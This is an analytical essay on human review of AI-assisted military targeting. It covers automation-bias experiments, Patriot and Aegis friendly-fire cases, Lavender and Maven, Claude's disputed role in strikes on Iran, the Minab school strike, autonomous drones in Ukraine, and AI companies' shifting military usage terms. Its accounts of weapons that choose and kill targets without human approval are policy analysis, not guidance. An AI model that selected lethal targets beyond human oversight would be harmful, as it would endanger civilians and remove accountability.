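If AI is not yet reliable enough to choose targets alone, a person has to catch its mistakes. People sometimes do, but they have also approved the machine's errors, and at least once a crew overruled a machine that was right and killed nearly 300 civilians.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on a grain truck because software labelled it a launcher. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a real launcher because the software did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an extreme civilian example. The UK Post Office's accounting system was faulty, and 736 branch managers were wrongfully prosecuted because people found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault.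 The opposite bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

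People changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of AI-advised changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

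Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for an untested one, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

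Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI's advice differed from the person's first answer, which should be about half of the trials with AI advice. But the cadets received AI advice in roughly 520 of the easier rounds, and the analysis includes 516 trials. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore be trials in which the AI's advice matched a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it.

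The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers, and the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. It probably made automation bias look weaker than it would be at a targeting desk, for two reasons. Respondents committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer working down an AI-made list sees the machine's answer first. Also, about half the advice was wrong, and a review of earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

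### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with similar abilities. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them, and, in their most automatic mode, fire unless a person stops them. But the two services trained their crews to use them differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for the Patriot missile defense system, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics later said the crews were trained with rote drills instead of practice in using their judgment. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors worked on identifying each contact. A 1991 Navy training document warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

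During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense reports that Patriot shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced new safety measures to put humans firmly in control.

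The crews also had an unusually hard job. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the war, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If Patriot had detected all nine attacks but mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about nearly a third of them, even though the system had classified 99.99 percent of the aircraft correctly.

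The Navy's more sceptical approach also failed in 1988, when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The human check made the outcome worse, because Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

Training is one explanation for these accidents. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers another, that the military buys and develops software with too little contact between the people who write it and the people who use it. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long. Even alert operators could not have seen this fault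 on their screens.

The accidents show that the same kind of approval can be a real check with one crew and a formality with another. There were too few to show which service's approach was safer, especially since the Army and Navy faced different conditions.

### How many errors remain

The number of errors left after review is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of recommended targets, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. If an AI recommends 1,000 targets and 10 percent are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20 percent of the errors leaves 80. The table gives other invented cases.

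| Case | Targets (N) | Error rate (e) | Share caught (c) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| More accurate AI, same review | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| Same AI, better review | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Very accurate AI, review catches nothing | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| Shorter list made by staff | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Halving the AI's error rate prevents as many uncaught errors here as tripling the share of errors that reviewers catch. Having reviewers catch half of all errors is only as effective as halving the error rate, so a sufficiently accurate AI can make up for reviewers who have stopped paying attention. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, fewer errors get through even if reviewers go from catching half of them to catching none.

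The last two rows show why a lower error rate can still lead to more wrongful strikes. Each target on the AI's list is one-fifth as likely to be wrong as one on the staff's reviewed list, but the AI's list is ten times as long, so it produces twice as many errors. Whether the AI's list is an improvement depends on whether the extra 900 strikes were worth making.

Reviewers also reject good targets. Suppose the reviewer who catches 20 percent of the errors also turns down 10 percent of the 900 correct recommendations. She rejects 110 targets, 90 of which are real launchers that can keep shelling the town. Her commander could easily conclude that she mostly gets in the way.

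The time reviewers have for each decision depends on the pace of decisions and the number of reviewers. Twenty reviewers who face 1,000 decisions an hour have 72 seconds for each. If the 1,000 decisions are spread over a day, as the first day's strikes on Iran were, twenty reviewers on duty around the clock have almost 29 minutes for each.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. The best-known account, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, summarises the disputed figures: 20 seconds of review per target, an error rate of 10 percent and a list of 37,000 targets. If all three are right, the list contained 3,700 errors, and one officer could have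 approved all of it in about five 40-hour weeks.

The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called the figures "baseless in fact". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Kahn and colleagues also think reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

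If so, the most important human decision was the choice of confidence level, made before anyone reviewed a target. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level gets a longer list of targets (N) with a larger share of errors (e). Reviewers would have to catch far more errors to keep the number they miss from rising, and they would have less time for each target.

The Maven Smart System brings a similar change to American targeting. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind it, began in 2017 and lost Google as a partner the following year, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. More than 100,000 personnel now use the system, according to Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Before 2026, about twenty people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had needed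 more than 2,000. Any of those 2,000 might have noticed a mistake, although most were not there to check targets.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Maven combines satellite imagery, radar and other data in one program. It can suggest targets, rank ways to hit them and recommend munitions. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon has since been moving its classified work to other companies' models after a dispute with Anthropic, and aims to finish by October.

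Reports disagree about how much Claude did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. NOTUS wrote that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Albergotti describes a much smaller role and says language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The number of strikes cannot settle this, because a model could have summarised a file on every target without choosing any. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a more definite claim from senior US officials that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

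### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the number at 175 or more. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separated them by 2016, Air Force Times reports.

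A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible for the strike. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post, in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that American forces appeared to have carried out the strike. The evidence for US responsibility is strong, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so the details still depend on anonymous sources.

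The same is true of the explanations for why nobody corrected the data. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

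AI's role in the strike remains unresolved. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Albergotti's sources blamed people. They thought the base had probably come from a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told The New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause. But in October EconoTimes relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

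Both accounts could be true. Software that reads an outdated database will recommend an outdated target, and a person who checks the recommendation against the same database will confirm it. In that case, human approval would have failed for the same reason whether the target came from Maven or from an analyst's list.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after US forces misidentified them. Both happened before language models had any role in American targeting, so a slower process run by people would not necessarily have spared the school. Albergotti argues that AI might have done better, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

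### What makes review work

Reviewers need more time for some targets than for others. Twenty reviewers with 1,000 decisions to make in an hour could spend 40 seconds on each of the 900 simplest and six minutes on each of the other 100. The danger is that staff could mistake a hard case for a simple one. A long-established military base looks like a simple case, so the school in Minab might well have been among the 900. Staff could reduce that risk by also sorting targets by the age of the evidence and giving the longer review to any target that has not been checked recently.

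More time helps little if reviewers see only what the AI saw. Suppose a list contains 100 errors, of which 40 come from an outdated database and 60 are visible in current images. Reviewers who look only at the images and catch half of the visible errors leave 70. Even if they had time to catch every visible error, 40 would remain. To catch those, they need another source, such as an internet search or an analyst who did not build the original file. The Cove suggests that a legal officer should ask whether the evidence shows the target to be lawful "independent of the AI". Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the AI's, as the respondents in both experiments did.

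Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. The people who reportedly warned that the intelligence on Iran was old had relevant information but could not make anyone act on it. An army could let reviewers hold a strike until someone rechecks the evidence, and could require a second officer's agreement to overrule them. It would miss some real targets as a result, as the reviewer who turned down 90 of them shows, so commanders have to accept this in advance. If commanders judge reviewers by how many targets they approve, few reviewers will keep refusing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there will be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

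Finally, reviewers can improve only if they find out when they were wrong. The Cove proposes that units record the model, its confidence and the supporting evidence for every strike an AI recommends, and review the results. But after many strikes nobody learns for certain what the missile hit, so armies should also test reviewers on cases with known answers. In an exercise, trainers could slip 50 wrong targets into a list, some with plausible but outdated files, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected ten, the best estimate of c would be 20 percent, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33 percent. The army would need a larger test to tell whether better training or a redesigned screen had made a difference.

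## When does waiting for a human cost too much?

Careful review takes time, and some attacks leave almost none. If a missile is seconds from a ship, requiring a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed. In other cases a person has time to decide but cannot reach the weapon because the enemy has jammed the link. Opponents of mandatory approval add that an enemy may not wait for human approval of its own attacks, and that people make fatal mistakes even when they have time to decide.

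### Forty drones and twenty seconds

Suppose forty attack drones approach a base at 50 metres a second, roughly the speed of the Shahed-type drones that Russia uses against Ukraine, and the base's radar detects them at 1,000 metres. The defenders have 20 seconds. An officer who needs three seconds to examine and approve each target can approve at most six of the forty in that time. The guns may not be able to hit all six, because they also need some of the 20 seconds.

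| Who approves what | Targets cleared in 20 seconds | What the defenders give up |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves each drone | 6 | Protection from the other 34 |
| Seven officers divide the drones and approve each one | 40 | Seven trained people on watch at all hours |
| One officer approves the whole swarm in three seconds | 40 | A separate look at each drone |
| A commander approves a zone, a time window and a target type beforehand | 40 | Any human look at the drones themselves |

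Earlier warning would also help. If the radar detected the swarm at 6,000 metres, one officer could approve all forty. Iran attacked Israel with over 300 drones and missiles in April 2024, according to CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America*. A ballistic missile covers the roughly 1,000 kilometres between the two countries in minutes, but a drone at 50 metres a second takes more than five hours, so a country that watches its approaches can have far more warning of a drone attack than a lone base.

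The last row of the table keeps more human judgment than it may seem to. The commander might ground her own drones, warn the local hospital, and then let the guns fire between two and four in the morning at small objects flying towards the base. A medical helicopter can fly as fast as the attackers, so she needs to know how well the radar measures size. But she can't react to individual cases. If a friendly drone with a broken radio comes back at three o'clock, nobody will look at it before the guns fire. An officer with an override would have 20 seconds to pick it out from forty attackers.

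Approval is worth waiting for only if the person decides well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, but he begins with his exhausted platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. He overstates the problem, since the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, but he is probably close to the truth when operators have three seconds per drone.

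### Emil Michael's argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, applies the argument from speed to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence system, which would put American weapons in space. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagines the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, he says, and an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further and says she thinks Golden Dome's command and control must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD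 official says*).

The laser is a convincing example, and US rules already exempt many defences of this kind from senior review. The space example is weaker, because ninety seconds is enough for a person to approve one launch. She could add little, though, if she saw only what the software saw. Michael's claim that the target is "something that's trying to get you" also assumes that the system has identified it correctly. If the system mistook a Chinese satellite launch for an attack and fired, the United States would destroy a Chinese rocket in peacetime. His examples also don't show that the software should be a general-purpose model such as Claude, since the Phalanx gun does a similar job without one.

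Michael says Anthropic offered him exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Pirate Wires quotes him as saying that the company wanted him to call whenever he needed another exception. Anthropic has called that account "patently false". Whoever is right, exceptions are hard to list in advance, which is a reason to base the rules on risk. Michael says the Pentagon is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on risk. Such rules could let the laser fire without human approval but still require a person to approve an attack on a house.

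Some of the delay that leaves bases exposed comes from approving equipment rather than deciding whether to fire. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September that tells officials to treat slow approvals of counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The memo covers radio frequencies, safety reviews and software clearances, and aims to cut the time for software clearances from months to days or weeks.

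### What autonomy has achieved in Ukraine

Ukraine's most widely used form of autonomy is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a vehicle, confirms it as the target and locks on, and software steers the rest of the way even if the link fails. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, while Ukrainian software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away. Even without jamming, the link can be too slow. With a signal delay of two to three seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 to 45 metres before the drone responds to its pilot.

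A March 2025 CSIS study put the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Autonomous navigation also meant crews could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These findings are consistent, because a weapon with a 15 percent success rate needs about seven attempts per hit on average, while one with a 75 percent success rate needs 1.3.

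How much autonomy improves the success rate depends on the comparison. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, and an unnamed Ukrainian official gave the same range for manual drones generally in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Autonomy roughly doubles those pilots' success rate. CSIS relied on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and nobody ran a controlled trial.

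The technology has since spread. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for those that strike supply lines further back. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by these longer-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Varenikova (2026) reported in The New York Times that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptors, which is a best case rather than an average.

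These numbers are good evidence for letting software steer a drone to its target, but little evidence on whether software should choose the target, because jamming cuts the link most often near the target, when the pilot has usually already chosen. Crews can also keep the pilot in control with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. The cable cannot be jammed, though it limits the drone's range. A Ukrainian pilot who expected more of these cables to be used told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles.

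### When the software chooses

There is much less public evidence about drones that choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that in mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers near the front. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. He says pilots who flew in afterwards found the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Three hits from ten drones is well below the rate CSIS reports for targets that people chose, but one small test is a poor guide to what the technology can do now.

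Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a human to verify targets in the final stage. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy wants to change that rule, but that the 64-drone interceptor battery he is building keeps a person at the last step. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

Russia appears to have used such a weapon in a city. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian experts cited in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, an operator sent the drone towards the station, and it then picked a final target, such as the propane tanks, by itself. The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. Code on a recovered computer showed which targets it could recognise.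 The evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war, and the Times did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

As at the imagined base, people had approved a place and a target type in advance, but the result was much worse. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". He argues that once a drone loses contact, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent for a death nobody foresaw. But people made the most dangerous decision, to attack a petrol station in a city. An artillery crew could have killed the same three civilians, though a pilot watching the video might have seen them and turned away. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks against objects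 that are not military by nature would have ruled out this attack.

The argument from speed therefore applies far better to the base than to the petrol station. If the guns shoot down a friendly drone by mistake, the army loses a machine, but a weapon that targets people can kill someone who was surrendering. Commanders also have more than 20 seconds to decide on most targets. The naval base beside the school in Minab had been there for years, so another day of checking would have done little harm. The brigade's rocket launcher falls in between. It can fire and drive off within minutes, which is a good reason to hurry but still leaves time for a person to look at a picture.

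### An enemy that does not wait

Michael wants more autonomy partly because rivals such as China could adopt it. Russia already seems to be doing so. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russian and Ukrainian drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By the following April, Bondar (2026) had concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept using it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts found no equipment on the V2U for an operator to control it, but they did find enough computing power to run targeting software. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that hundreds or thousands of such drones could plausibly be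 fighting within a few years.

Russia's example does not show that the United States must put frontier models in weapons to keep up. Bondar finds that Russia adapts openly released models rather than competing in frontier AI. American companies made more than half of the AI-related components that investigators recovered from Russian drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried an Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that resellers supply (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Tighter control of resellers might slow Russia without requiring anyone to copy it.

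Much less is known about China. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes it as mobilizing its technology and industry to become a world-class military power. That concerns China's capacity, not how much its commanders would let machines decide. Michael's example of a Chinese missile is hypothetical, and the narrow ban China has proposed would permit a great deal.

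A country does not have to let machines choose human targets just because its rival does. The best defence against a swarm of autonomous drones is a system that shoots them down quickly, and such a system does not need to be able to target soldiers. A country that kept humans in charge of choosing human targets might still be at a disadvantage if machines proved much better than people at finding them, but no public data show that they are.

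### Escalation at machine speed

Small Wars Journal warns that automatic defences could themselves contribute to a battlefield "flash crash", a term for the sudden plunges that automated trading can cause in stock markets. If one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences, and the two could escalate before anyone intervenes.

Suppose two navies face each other in a strait, and one ship's software mistakes a surveillance drone for an attacker and fires at the ship that launched it. If the software on both sides automatically returns every shot, and each exchange takes 20 seconds, the navies will exchange fire 30 times in the ten minutes an admiral needs to reach a minister. Unlike a stock exchange, which can halt trading and cancel the worst trades, the navies could not undo the sinking of a ship.

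How far automated fire escalates depends on what the software may shoot at. If both sides' systems may attack only incoming objects, the firing stops when no more arrive. If the systems may also hit the ships and launchers behind those objects, each side's fire triggers more from the other. A government could therefore automate interception but require human approval for return fire, which would remove most of the danger with little disadvantage to the defenders. Phalanx has long worked roughly like this, and no war is known to have started because of it. Leaders would still need time to decide whether to return fire, and software that advises them may not help, given how deadlines seemed to affect the language models in Payne's war games.

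### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. An army can measure how many seconds of warning its radar gives and how often its guns would hit a friendly aircraft. It could also compare how many real targets and how many wrong ones drones hit when software chooses the targets and when a pilot does. That comparison matters most for attacks, and nobody has published it. Evidence could also establish what China has built, though that information may be secret.

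Almost everyone would let a gun at the base destroy a drone to save the people sleeping nearby, so differences in values hardly affect that decision. They matter much more when the targets are people. Suppose tests showed that letting drones choose targets in a front-line district would save thirty of a brigade's soldiers in a year and kill five villagers whom a human check would have spared. The colonel and the villagers could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether to allow it. Heyns would object even if the drones saved villagers as well.

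Hoskins says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That is a plausible prediction, but it does not justify whatever the country does, and the law of war still binds a state that is losing. The threat does affect who bears the risk. In Ukraine, the soldiers autonomy might save and many of the villagers it might kill are citizens of the same state, whose government has to answer to both. A government fighting abroad answers to its soldiers' families but not to the villagers, so it has more reason to distrust its own judgment that saving soldiers justifies the risk to villagers.

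## What do AI developers promise, and in what words?

The companies that build frontier models set rules about military work in their usage policies and in contracts with the Pentagon. The usage policies are public and cover ordinary customers, and a company can rewrite them at any time. The contracts can replace those policies for military users, and the public rarely sees them in full. Several companies have loosened their rules since 2024, and most now let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose.

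### Bans that disappeared

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI rewrote the policy that week and dropped the second phrase, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version still told users not to harm others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

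The deleted phrase had covered many military uses. An analyst who used ChatGPT to summarise intercepted radio traffic for a brigade would have broken the old rule, but would break the new one only if summarising counted as using a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous to help run an army's command systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

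In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Also in 2018, after the petition, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. The pledge was narrower than it sounded, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. If a brigade had used such a model to rank targets, whether the pledge covered that use would have depended only on the word "implementation".

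Google removed the pledge in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and ways to collect feedback, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead it. This argument is a reason to work with the military, but it does not explain what oversight would be appropriate.

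Meta made a similar change. From 2023, the licence for its publicly downloadable Llama models banned "military" and "warfare" uses. In November 2024, the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

The companies' terms have since converged, partly because the Pentagon asked for it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI accepted that standard for classified work in February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic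 senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had revealed little about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She also pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, so a limit to lawful use does not rule them out.

Anthropic's public rules are the strictest. Its *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, forbids customers to develop or operate software for weapons or to track people for "battlefield management". But Anthropic can agree on different limits with a government if it judges the safeguards adequate, a right it had already reserved in 2024, so readers can't reliably tell from the public text what an army may do with Claude.

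| Company and document | Wording and date | What it forbids | Who decides | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public policy | No weapons software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" (November 2026) | Nearly all weapons work | Anthropic | Governments can get different terms |
| Anthropic, statement on Pentagon work | No "fully autonomous weapons" (February 2026) | Weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop | Anthropic, through its contract | May change as models improve |
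| OpenAI, public policy | No "military and warfare" (before January 2024) | All military use | OpenAI | Removed in January 2024 |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract | "All lawful purposes", with a clause on autonomous weapons (February 2026) | Directing such weapons where rules require human control | Whoever writes the rules, often the Pentagon | Surveillance limits added in March 2026 |
| Google, AI principles | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is injury (2018) | Building weapons | Google | Removed in February 2025 |
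| Google, Pentagon contract | "Any lawful government purpose" (April 2026) | Unlawful use; it only advises against some others | Mostly the Pentagon | None reported |
| Microsoft, Pentagon agreement | "Lawful operational use" (May 2026) | Nothing beyond the law, as far as the Pentagon has disclosed | Mostly the Pentagon | None reported |
| Meta, Llama licence | No "military" or "warfare" uses (2023) | All military use | Meta | US agencies exempted in November 2024 |
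| xAI, Pentagon agreement | "All lawful use" (February 2026) | Nothing beyond the law, as far as anyone has reported | Mostly the Pentagon | Joined the May 2026 agreements as part of SpaceX |

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the contract included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that this stopped short of Anthropic's position and stayed close to existing Pentagon policy.

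The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It also listed three "red lines". One is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". That red line has no exceptions, but the contract's three-sentence passage on weapons does.

The first sentence lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these conditions add almost nothing. Operational requirements are whatever the military's operations require, and the military could probably write the protocols itself.

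The second sentence bars the system from being "used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids nothing by itself. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the law of armed conflict does not require a person to approve each attack. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that Directive 3000.09 doesn't either, since it requires only an "appropriate" level of human judgment.

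Suppose an OpenAI model guided the munition that searches farmland for launchers. If the senior officials had approved the weapon and a commander had set the time and area, Pentagon policy would not require anyone to approve the particular launcher, so the clause would let the model choose the target. The word "independently" weakens the clause further, because a government lawyer could argue that a model working within a commander's limits is not acting independently.

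A defender of the contract could reply that appropriate human judgment is a form of human control. The clause would then forbid only the weapons that the directive already forbids. It would still have some value, because if the Pentagon fielded such a weapon with OpenAI's model, it would be breaking a contract as well as its own policy, and OpenAI could end the agreement.

The same sentence also prohibits the system from taking over other "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules. This clause matters most for nuclear weapons. It bars an OpenAI model from deciding to launch them if the 2022 posture review's commitment to keep a human in the loop still stands. It does not apply to the model that ranks 400 targets, because a commander still decides which ones to strike.

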